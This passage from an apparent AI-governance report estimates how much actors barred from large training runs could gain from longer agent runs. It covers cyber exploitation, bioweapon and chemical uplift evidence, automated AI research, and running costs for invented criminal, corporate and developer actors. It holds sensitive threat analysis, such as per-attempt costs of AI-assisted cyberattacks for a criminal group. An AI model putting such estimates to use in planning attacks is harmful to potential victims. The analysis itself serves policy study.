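A laboratory experiment can be a reliable checker, but it takes days or weeks, uses up materials, and needs somebody to carry it out. Much of the necessary skill is manual and visual, and comes with experience. The answers to all three questions are therefore worse than for software. The early plateau on HealthBench suggests the same, although answering medical questions is very different from laboratory work.

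The best evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the laboratory techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

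Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and could repeat each task as often as they liked, but more than nine in ten did not complete the core tasks.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit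 to novices from those models is therefore quite plausible, but a very large one is not.

The trial is weaker evidence about longer runs and scaffolds than its size suggests. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, a little over half of what AISI allows a model for one attempt at a short cyber task in its small-budget tests. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. But they were asking questions in a chat, which is different from having an agent work through a problem for a day. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or the effect of additional scaffolds and tools.

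The trial results also don't show what later models could do. Most of the models tested were released by mid-2025, and they often made mistakes when a task required analysing data instead of explaining a procedure. According to Hong and colleagues, newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors of that kind. A better scaffold might therefore remove the obstacle of data analysis but not the manual ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does.

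The trial also did not test trained users. Participants had four hours of general instruction in using language models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. An experienced biologist would ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer, in effect acting as a fast, partial checker. The novices' results are therefore a poor guide to a state programme with its own scientists, who might gain more from the same model or might need it less.

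On computer-based tasks, by contrast, access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The biggest gain was on a coding task, where the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. There was no gain on long written answers about virology. The study measured the effect of having a model at all, not of running it for longer, but it suggests that the computer-based stages of biological work will respond sooner than the laboratory stages.

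Chemistry has the same slow physical feedback, so the same reasoning applies. But Hong and colleagues' trial covered only biology, and the balance between written knowledge and manual skill may differ for chemical weapons, so an estimate for chemistry should have a wider range.

For either hazard, the most useful test would give two groups the same model, with one using it only as a chatbot and the other using it in long agent runs with a good scaffold. The trial instead compared people who had models with people who had none, so its result combines the benefit of the model itself with any gain from longer runs and scaffolds.

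### AI research

Excluded actors could also use the models they hold to look for better ways of training new ones, and this search would not need a large training run. It would make the ban less effective, though it would not cause harm directly. If they found a method that needed half the compute, a run at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that previously needed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

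A computer can check some of this work very well, for example by measuring how fast a piece of code runs or how well a small model learns. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a search program built around Google's existing Gemini models, was an early demonstration. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a collection of programs and has the language model repeatedly alter some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually written by the user, scores each new version, and the best become the starting point for the next round.

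Google DeepMind applied the system to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It reports that the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. The system also found a way to make one of the main calculations in training Gemini 23% faster, but total training time fell by only 1%, presumably because that calculation took up about a twentieth of it.

One percent is very little, and it would not allow any more training under the treaty's cap, because the cap counts arithmetic operations and this change made the same kind of calculation run faster. It would help an actor short of chips or time. To get more out of a capped run, excluded actors need methods that help a model learn more from each operation. Agents have had some success in finding these too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions evaluations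 in which agents did better than human experts at optimising the training of models on the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one. The ban therefore prevents excluded actors from verifying the improvements that matter most. They could test at small scale and hope that the result carries over, while the authorised project could test at any scale. If both sides search for improvements, the project should gain more, so the frontier gap would probably grow even as the safe period shrank.

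The search software is not a serious obstacle. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The paper also reports that open-weight models performed well for their cost.

Most research doesn't come with a score, though. To study this harder kind of work, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who had written those papers and submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days with $3,000 for the model and separate funds for experiments.

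The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' ideas. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after small and badly chosen tests, and then written up thorough negative results of little interest.

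More compute would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers had repeatedly rejected their drafts and raised many of the same complaints as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

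A better scaffold might have helped a little. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, which restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to develop the one it chose. Its paper had many of the same faults. Longer reasoning did make a difference, as the papers were much worse in trial runs with reasoning switched off.

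Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, but that matters less for excluded actors with older models, which may be no better than the ones in the study.

### Which gains to count

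The time-horizon multipliers for longer runs apply directly only to cyber, and within cyber they fit work on a private copy better than attacks on a defended network. Biology and chemistry have no measured multiplier, so an analyst should start by assuming a small gain at the laboratory bench and test larger values as a separate case. Gains in AI research should be counted in the estimate of how strong a model excluded actors could train later under the cap. The table's ratings of likely gain and confidence are judgements based on this evidence.

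| Hazard | Checker | Evidence | Likely gain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Fast, on a private copy | Fort and Vidoc Security found known flaws with public models when given the code or file; clearbluejar found one by scanning, among many false reports | Large | High |
| Building working exploits | Fast, on a private copy | Neither replication attempted one; Kimi K3 did far worse than the strongest models | Moderate, where the model sometimes succeeds | Medium |
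| Attacking a defended network | Clear, but failures can alert defenders | Models completed simulated attacks with no defenders present | Smaller than in simulations | Low |
| Biological weapons | Slow and physical | Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit for novices with mid-2025 models, and did not test long agent runs | Small in the laboratory, larger on a computer | Low to medium |
| Chemical weapons | Slow and physical | Inference from biology | Small in the laboratory | Low |
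| AI research with a measurable goal | Fast for small models, barred for large ones | Google DeepMind cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Moderate for small models, unknown for large ones | Medium |
| Open-ended AI research | No proven one | Kirgis and colleagues saw capable engineering but two rejected papers | Small with current models | Low to medium |

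## Work out how much excluded actors could afford to run

The largest measured gains in cyber came from budgets of tens of millions of tokens per attempt. A group has to buy those tokens or generate them on its own chips, so a small group may be unable to reproduce a gain measured in a government test.

### Does holding the weights still matter?

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord made the original case that having a model's weights matters less when each task needs more inference compute. He imagined that the training compute of frontier models levels off at about that of GPT-4, while the inference compute for each task grows 100 times. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for every run. At the scale on which people use leading models, the running costs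 would far exceed the training cost. By the same reasoning, open-weight models would become less useful and less dangerous. Chips that could run a million copies of a model could also run only 10,000 if each copy needed 100 times the compute.

There is some evidence that recent progress carries this kind of cost. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the model he assumed it was built on. Longer output accounted for 63%, 82% and 92% of the improvement on three science and mathematics benchmarks. On the 82% benchmark, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, and users pay for that length each time they run the model.

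Ord's October 2025 version of the governance argument is milder. He argues that heavy inference would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, and the benefits and risks of open-weight models. He makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They don't run a model at scale, so the cost hardly deters them. Inference scaling increases the number of models that are dangerous in their hands, because a weaker model can reach the required level by working for longer.

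A monopoly also undermines one step of Ord's original argument, which values stolen weights at the cost of training a replacement. Under a ban, excluded actors would not be allowed to train a replacement at any price, so the weights could be worth far more to them than the training cost. They would still have to pay to run the model, and whether that expense protects anyone depends on how large it is.

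### The price of an attempt

A single attempt costs little. In its March 2026 study with Irregular, AISI paid about $10 on average for a cyber run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns cost from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and a few approached $100.

In July, AISI compared the cost of two open-weight models with that of closed models of similar skill on short tasks. The last column of the table covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

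| Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

At these prices, 50 million tokens on Opus would cost about $42, four times the average cost in the March study. That average is probably lower partly because some runs succeed early and stop.

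These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. For an excluded actor with its own chips, the running cost matters more than the price. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* argues that when many companies compete to run the same open-weight model, the lowest price should be close to the running cost, provided that the cheapest company isn't losing money. A closed model has no such competition, so its price can include a large profit. Some of the gap in the table may therefore be profit, and a barred developer could run its own closed model for less than it used to charge.

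The cheapest model is not the best for long attacks. GLM-5.2 got much further than DeepSeek V4-Pro on AISI's simulated network, but it costs 39 times as much to run. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* predicted, before the stronger Kimi K3 was released, that K3 would cost much more than other open-weight models.

Failed attempts cost money too, so Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p. If Kimi K3 cost as much as Opus, its one success in ten runs on the simulated network would put its cost per success at about $850. If the true success rate were only 1%, the cost would be $8,500, which an organised criminal group could still afford.

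AISI and Irregular found that on difficult challenges, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the token budget grew. With a very small budget, almost no run succeeds, so nearly all the money is wasted. With a very large one, the extra money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem at all. An excluded actor who wants to save money would choose a budget near the point where cost per success is lowest, which may be well below the budget at which the model performs best. One who needs a single success against a particular target may be willing to pay for a larger budget.

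### Three invented actors

Suppose a criminal group has 8 accelerators (AI chips), a mid-sized company has 1,000, and a barred AI developer has 100,000. The number of attempts each can make depends on how many tokens each chip handles per second.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. According to *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, a single Nvidia B300 chip running the model handles 71,955 tokens a second when each user receives 50 tokens of output a second.

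The speed is so high because nearly all of those tokens are input, much of which the chip has already processed. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replays, a typical request contains 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. An agent sends its accumulated record back to the model at every step, and the software that runs the model can reuse its earlier calculations. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a similar benchmark that explicitly counts this reused input in its totals. AISI's token budgets also include what the model reads, so it makes sense to divide one figure by the other. Cyber runs may reread less than coding sessions do, though, which would make them slower.

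At 71,955 tokens per second, one chip handles about 6.2 billion tokens in a day (86,400 seconds), enough for 124 attempts of 50 million tokens each.

The same figures can be used to estimate how many agents can work at once. At 50 tokens a second, an agent receives 413 tokens in about 8 seconds. It therefore gets through roughly 88,400 tokens in that time, or 10,700 a second, and one chip can serve about seven such agents. This is only a rough guide because it treats every request as typical and ignores the time agents spend waiting for tools.

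The table also shows that the chip's total output falls to 11,247 tokens a second when each user receives 75 tokens a second. The rent is SemiAnalysis' retail price of $4.25 per chip-hour.

| Actor | Attempts a day (50 tokens/s) | Attempts a day (75 tokens/s) | Agents at once (50 and 75 tokens/s) | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group, 8 chips | 990 | 155 | 54 and 6 | $820 |
| Mid-sized company, 1,000 chips | 124,000 | 19,400 | 6,700 and 700 | $102,000 |
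| Barred developer, 100,000 chips | 12.4 million | 1.9 million | 670,000 and 70,000 | $10.2 million |

Renting chips costs between $0.82 and $5.25 per attempt. The lower figure is close to AISI's price for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about $0.60 for 50 million tokens. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.44 for a very large company that owns its chips.

The lower column of attempts is safer to use. A sixfold drop in speed between two neighbouring settings is suspicious, and it coincides with a change of serving software. SemiAnalysis also lists a fastest time of 0.0 milliseconds per output token, which can't be right, so other figures may be wrong too. Some tests spread the model over several machines, and an owner of only eight chips might not reach the same speed per chip. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take about 800 gigabytes, so a hobbyist with a gaming card couldn't run this model.

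A better model would further reduce the number of attempts the criminal group could make. If the whole price difference between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro reflects chip time, the group could make about 26 attempts a day with GLM-5.2 instead of 990. It could still complete 22 attempts of 100 million tokens each in under two days. Running costs therefore provide very little protection against a single operation, even by the smallest of these actors.

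### A research workforce

An actor that wanted 5,000 agents to work on AI research day and night, all year, would need about 740 chips if it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens a second. Renting them would cost about $28 million a year. At 75 tokens a second, it would need about 7,100 chips, which would cost about $266 million a year.

Even that assumes a cheap model. At AISI's price for GLM-5.2, and with the same token use as in the 50-token case, 5,000 agents would cost nearly $800 million a year. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which used a closed model for real research, gives another check. One of their agents spent $3,000 on the model in just over two days. At that rate, one agent would cost about $500,000 a year, more than most researchers earn, and 5,000 would cost about $2.5 billion. As Ord foresaw, the first AI systems able to do a job may cost more than the people who do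 it now.

The agents would also need chips for their experiments. The criminal group could run a few dozen agents at best, with no chips left for experiments. The company could run 5,000 agents only at the faster setting for the chip, and they would use three-quarters of its chips. The barred developer could run 5,000 agents at either setting and still have more than 90% of its chips free.

Ord's original argument therefore holds for this kind of use but largely fails for the other. An analyst estimating the risk of a cyberattack or of help with a weapon should assume that anyone with a few good chips or a few thousand dollars can run an open-weight model at full strength. For AI research, the estimate should depend on how many chips each excluded actor has.

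### Which falls in cost would survive a ban

These costs are for 2026, but a monopoly might last for years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, argues that the burden is temporary because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much.

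But this compares two different models, and someone had to train the second. Epoch AI attributes the general trend to smaller models that match older large ones, training that makes reasoning more concise, better serving software, and cheaper hardware. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes. Excluded actors could no longer get the first two through large training runs, so Epoch AI's reply to Ord is much weaker for them than for everyone else.

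Epoch AI's earlier price data suggests that most of the fall in prices came from new models. It tracked the cheapest model that reached each of several scores on six benchmarks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, matched GPT-4's score on a test of graduate-level science for $0.12. Every step in that series was a switch to a different model. Across all the benchmarks and scores, only two price drops came from a price cut on the model that was already cheapest: GPT-3 fell from $60 to $20, and a small Llama 2 model fell from $0.20 to $0.13.

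The data leaves out reasoning models, and Epoch AI later warned that developers may have trained models to do well on these particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also listed several possible causes but did not model them, so the data doesn't separate their effects.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separated some of them in *The Price of Progress*. They combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, to get the cost of the whole test instead of the price per token. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, so Ord and Epoch AI can both be right.

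To isolate the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues compared all models with open-weight ones, which should carry little profit because anyone can offer them. They then divided the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware costs and called the remainder algorithmic progress. The causes multiply, so the shares in the table come from the logarithms of their yearly factors. GPQA Diamond is the science test, and AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems.

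| Cause | GPQA Diamond, fall per year | Share | AIME, fall per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 times | 70% | 3.3 times | 48% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 21% | 1.4 times | 15% |
| Competition | 1.2 times | 9% | 2.5 times | 37% |
| All causes | 5.3 times | 100% | 11.7 times | 100% |

Algorithmic progress accounts for the largest share of the fall on both tests, but a ban would stop only part of it. Gundlach and colleagues count better training data, distillation and new model designs, which all require training, together with any improvement in serving software, which doesn't. They don't give separate figures for the two. For open-weight models alone, which removes the effect of competition, hardware accounts for 23% of the fall on both tests. An excluded actor who can buy new chips would keep that 23% and an unknown part of the other 77%.

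The estimate is also uncertain. The 90% range for algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8 times a year. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, rather than only those with the best performance for their price, the estimated algorithmic progress on that test disappeared. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same study but gives a slightly different hardware figure, about 1.3 times a year.

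At the recent rate for open-weight models, a factor of 4.6 a year, the cost of a given capability would fall by a factor of 97 in three years. Cheaper hardware alone would reduce it by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 over the same period, and an actor who can't buy new chips wouldn't get that reduction.

Hobbyists would lose the most from a training ban. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. This happens through new small models, because the original large ones don't fit. A ban that allowed small training runs wouldn't stop this completely. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, excluded actors could still distil a model they hold into a smaller one, but they would have no newer model to distil.

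Better serving software can still lower the cost of running an old model. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), relaying SemiAnalysis' measurements, reports that software alone raised output per unit of power on Nvidia's B200 chips about 1.7-fold in roughly six weeks. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) headlines a 100-fold improvement in the 26 days after the model's release, but most owners should expect far less, because that figure probably reflects a setup that worked very badly on the first day. Engineers make the easiest improvements soon after a release, so a model that has been out for a year when the ban begins will have little of this gain left.

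The choice of chip affects the cost of running a model more than a year of progress does. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the same model at the same speed on two current systems. Running it costs $0.02 per million tokens on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 and $0.12 on AMD's MI355X, even though the AMD chip is cheaper by the hour. An excluded actor with chips like the MI355X could therefore pay six times as much for each attempt.

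It seems reasonable to start a forecast from the measured cost of running each model today on the chips the actor has. Actors who can keep buying new chips would then get 1.3 to 1.4 times as many tokens for their money each year. For a model released shortly before the ban, the forecast should also include a one-time software improvement of up to about 2 times, a judgement based mainly on the B200 result.

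## Convert the gain into months of lead

So far, the gain from longer runs has been expressed as a multiple of the time horizon, such as the sevenfold rise at the frontier of AISI's cyber tasks. A government that wants to know how long a monopoly would last needs a figure in months. The usual way to convert the gain is to calculate how long ordinary frontier progress would have taken to produce the same improvement.

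### The formula

Suppose an actor multiplies its token budget by m, and the budget elasticity is e. The time horizon grows by a factor of mᵉ, which is e × log₂(m) doublings. If frontier models double their horizon every D months at a fixed token budget, then

months gained = D × e × log₂(m)

For the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber tasks, the budget rises from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, so m is 20 and log₂(m) is 4.3. An elasticity of 0.65 gives 2.8 doublings of the horizon. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the frontier's 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with 2.5 million tokens per task. At that rate, the larger budget is worth about 13 months of progress.

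| Measurement | Rise in horizon | Doublings | D | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, current frontier | 2 to 14 hours | 2.8 | 4.7 months | 13 |
| AISI, one recent model | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 2.6 | 4.7 months | 12 |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 1.8 | 5.7 months | 10 |

Lyptus's figures, as The Decoder reported them, cover only a fivefold rise in tokens. At the same elasticity, a twentyfold rise would be worth 19 months. That elasticity is probably too high, because Lyptus seems to have given failed runs a second attempt.

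When both horizons are known, their ratio gives the number of doublings directly. The elasticity is useful for untested budgets. For example, at an elasticity of 0.6, ten times the tokens gives two doublings, or about 9 months.

The doubling time, D, is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out, which would make the frontier gain 12 to 14 months. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months, which would make the gain 22 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the 4.7-month trend, and the institute cannot yet tell whether they belong to a faster one. If they do, each doubling corresponds to fewer months.

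A monopoly is supposed to let the authorised project slow down, but the same gain is worth more months of lead if it does. If the project's horizon doubled only once a year, the 2.8 doublings would be worth 34 months. A training-free gain that looks modest during a race could therefore use up most of a long pause.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats all doublings as equal, although the evidence is much better for short tasks than for long ones. The UK AI Security Institute's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

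It also assumes that the actor was not already using the larger budget.

The most doubtful assumption is that e stays constant as budgets grow. *When Agents Slow Down* compared long runs with simply starting again. Suppose one side makes ten independent attempts at a problem and the other makes one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one that the first side has the best attempt. Each tenfold increase in odds equals 400 points on the Elo scale, so independent attempts always gain 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

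The experiment ran four commercial coding agents on 14 open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per run. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all four gained less on the combined results. Elo points do not convert into time horizons, but the smaller gains are a good reason to expect a lower elasticity at 500 million tokens than at 50 million.

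*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found limits in ten leading models. Performance levelled off as runs got longer, and repeated attempts helped less than they could have because the models often failed to choose the right answer among those they had produced. The study left out methods that compress the record of a run, which AISI's scaffold does, so AISI's runs may stay productive for longer.

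AISI's rough guide to token use suggests a gentler decline. If an hour of human work takes millions of tokens and a 40-hour week takes billions, the elasticity over that range is about 0.53, only a little below the measured values. Both token figures are very approximate, however.

### A cross-check through training compute

Analysts can also convert a compute-equivalent gain into months by estimating how long frontier training compute takes to grow by the same factor.

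Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. If better algorithms also triple what each operation achieves every year, which is an assumption here, effective training compute grows 15-fold a year. A compute-equivalent gain of C is then worth 12 × ln(C) / ln(15) months of lead. The range of 5 to 20 from Davidson and colleagues converts to about 7 to 13 months.

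That is close to the 10 to 13 months from time horizons, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the fivefold growth rate describes the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its training compute, or growth of at most 1.6 times a year. At that rate, and with the same assumption about algorithms, the range becomes 13 to 23 months.

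The same article estimates that the training methods behind reasoning models were worth roughly ten times more pre-training. Combining that with the threefold yearly gain from algorithms brings growth back to about 12-fold a year and the range to 8 to 15 months. But the threefold figure may already include some of reasoning's benefit. This rough cross-check shows only that the answer is probably closer to one year than to one month or five years.

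Adding the two results together to get 20 months or more would count much of the same improvement twice. The scaffold LATS, for instance, had a compute-equivalent gain of at least 10 on a programming test, but it used about 80 times the inference compute. At the exchange rate described below, that much extra inference would by itself be worth about 23 times the training compute. The search procedure may be what makes the extra inference useful, but the actor still gets only one gain from the two together.

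The time-horizon figures reflect changes only in the token budget, while Davidson and colleagues' range includes fine-tuning, which a strict estimate of training-free gains would leave out. An analyst should therefore base the estimate on the time-horizon result and use Davidson and colleagues' range only to check that the estimate is reasonable.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

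A more direct comparison measures how much extra inference compute a weaker model needs to match one with more training. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) studied this for several techniques and found that the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on the task. The last column of the table converts the paper's estimates into months at the 15-fold growth rate.

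| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times | 10 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | 20 |
| Code and formal proofs with cheap checking | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 31 to 41 |

These estimates are for models of GPT-4's generation, which mostly answered straight away. Villalobos and Atkinson expected such models to have a lot of unused potential because a company serving millions of people wants each answer to be cheap. Reasoning models already use some of that potential, so an excluded actor who starts with one can't add the full 20 months to the model's published score.

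Combining techniques helps less than the table might suggest. Villalobos and Atkinson found some cases where two techniques together saved as much as their separate savings combined, but they thought these cases were unusual. They put the overall limit for combinations at a factor of about 100 to 1,000 in training compute.

They also trained programs of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how far ahead each one searched. At low playing strength, about 40 times more search could replace 10 times more training. As the programs approached perfect play, the trade-off disappeared, because a larger network could no longer make up for too little search. Epoch AI later wrote that the trade-off generally holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

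*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) repeated the comparison with reasoning models. Its main result is that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times more inference compute. By that rule, AISI's twentyfold rise in tokens would substitute for an 8.5-fold increase in training compute, or nine to ten months of lead.

The token counts behind that result suggest a better exchange rate between tokens and training compute. On a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach a certain score, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many rather than 25. At that rate, a twentyfold rise in tokens would replace a factor of 13 in training compute, or about 11 months. Ord's essay for Forethought estimates that ten times the inference compute often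 does as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, which would make a twentyfold rise equal to 7 to 13 months.

Ruiloba Portilla also found a plateau among models from every half-year period, although the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. In Ord's hypothetical case, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. At the exchange rate above, that much extra inference would replace about 700 times more training compute, close to the 1,000 times the case requires. But a model would probably reach its plateau long before it could use 10,000 times as many tokens.

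On harder benchmarks, smaller models also tend to get less from each extra token. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had 9 times the training compute, and its score on a scientific programming test rose about five times as much per extra token. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. An exchange rate from a short science test may therefore overstate the capability of excluded actors when the feared task is long and difficult.

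The analysis has limitations. It compares the best-scoring models within each range of token use, and those models also differ in age and design. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it on a fellowship at the institute that drafted the treaty by Scher and colleagues. It concludes that caps on training compute are still useful. The plateaus support that conclusion, but the yearly gains from a fixed training budget could weaken a cap.

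### When both sides use longer runs

Subtracting the 13-month gain from the monopoly's lead gives the wrong answer if the authorised project can use longer runs too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trailed closed models by 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Subtracting 13 months from that gap would put GLM-5.3 about half a year ahead of the frontier.

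Of AISI's two models, the recent one has a horizon 1.6 doublings, or about 7 months, behind the frontier at 2.5 million tokens. That gap is close to the lag Epoch AI reports for open-weight models, so the recent model can stand in for the best model available to excluded actors. The table gives the gap to the frontier for different combinations of budgets.

| Project's budget | Excluded actors' budget | Project's horizon | Excluded actors' horizon | Frontier gap |
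|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2 hours | 40 minutes | 7 months |
| 50 million | 2.5 million | 14 hours | 40 minutes | 13 months |
| 50 million | 50 million | 14 hours | 4 hours | 5 months |
| 2.5 million | 50 million | 2 hours | 4 hours | Excluded actors lead by 5 months |

The rows with equal budgets compare the same two models, so they should give the same gap. They differ by two months because the inputs are rough. More importantly, comparing these rows with the others shows that excluded actors shorten the gap only if they raise their budgets while the project does not, or if the project had raised its budget first. A government lab has strong reasons to use large budgets, so longer runs may leave the frontier gap unchanged.

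The gaps at 50 million tokens use a smaller D. If the 60% steeper trend that AISI found at that budget applies to the 4.7-month estimate, D falls to 2.9 months. A project already working at 50 million tokens would then lose about 8 months of its lead, instead of 13, when excluded actors match its budget.

A steeper trend at large budgets also means that elasticity rises with each generation of models. The frontier gains about 2.6 doublings a year at 2.5 million tokens and 4.1 at 50 million, so the benefit of the larger budget grows by 1.5 doublings a year. That twentyfold rise in tokens is about 4.3 doublings, so elasticity rises by about 0.35 a year. If the frontier model has an elasticity of 0.65, a model seven months behind it would have an elasticity of about 0.45.

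AISI's recent model had a higher elasticity, at 0.60. The figures are consistent if the frontier's horizon at 2.5 million tokens was closer to 1.5 hours than 2, which would make the frontier's elasticity 0.75. Either way, the authorised project's new models should gain more from each increase in budget than the ageing models outside it.

### One step or continuing growth

The safe period, by contrast, shrinks when excluded actors raise their token budgets, even if the project does the same. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million gives them a one-time gain of about 2.6 doublings, and they have to keep raising the budget to gain more.

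The next table shows what different rates of budget growth would add at an elasticity of 0.6. The hardware growth rate comes from the earlier estimates of falling costs. The rate of 4.6 comes from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown that much in a year. The tenfold rate is invented.

| Yearly growth in token budget | Doublings a year | Months per doubling |
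|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times, from cheaper hardware alone | 0.26 | 46 |
| 4.6 times, as for world agent capacity | 1.3 | 9 |
| 10 times (invented) | 2.0 | 6 |
| 19 times, to match a 4.7-month frontier | 2.6 | 4.7 |

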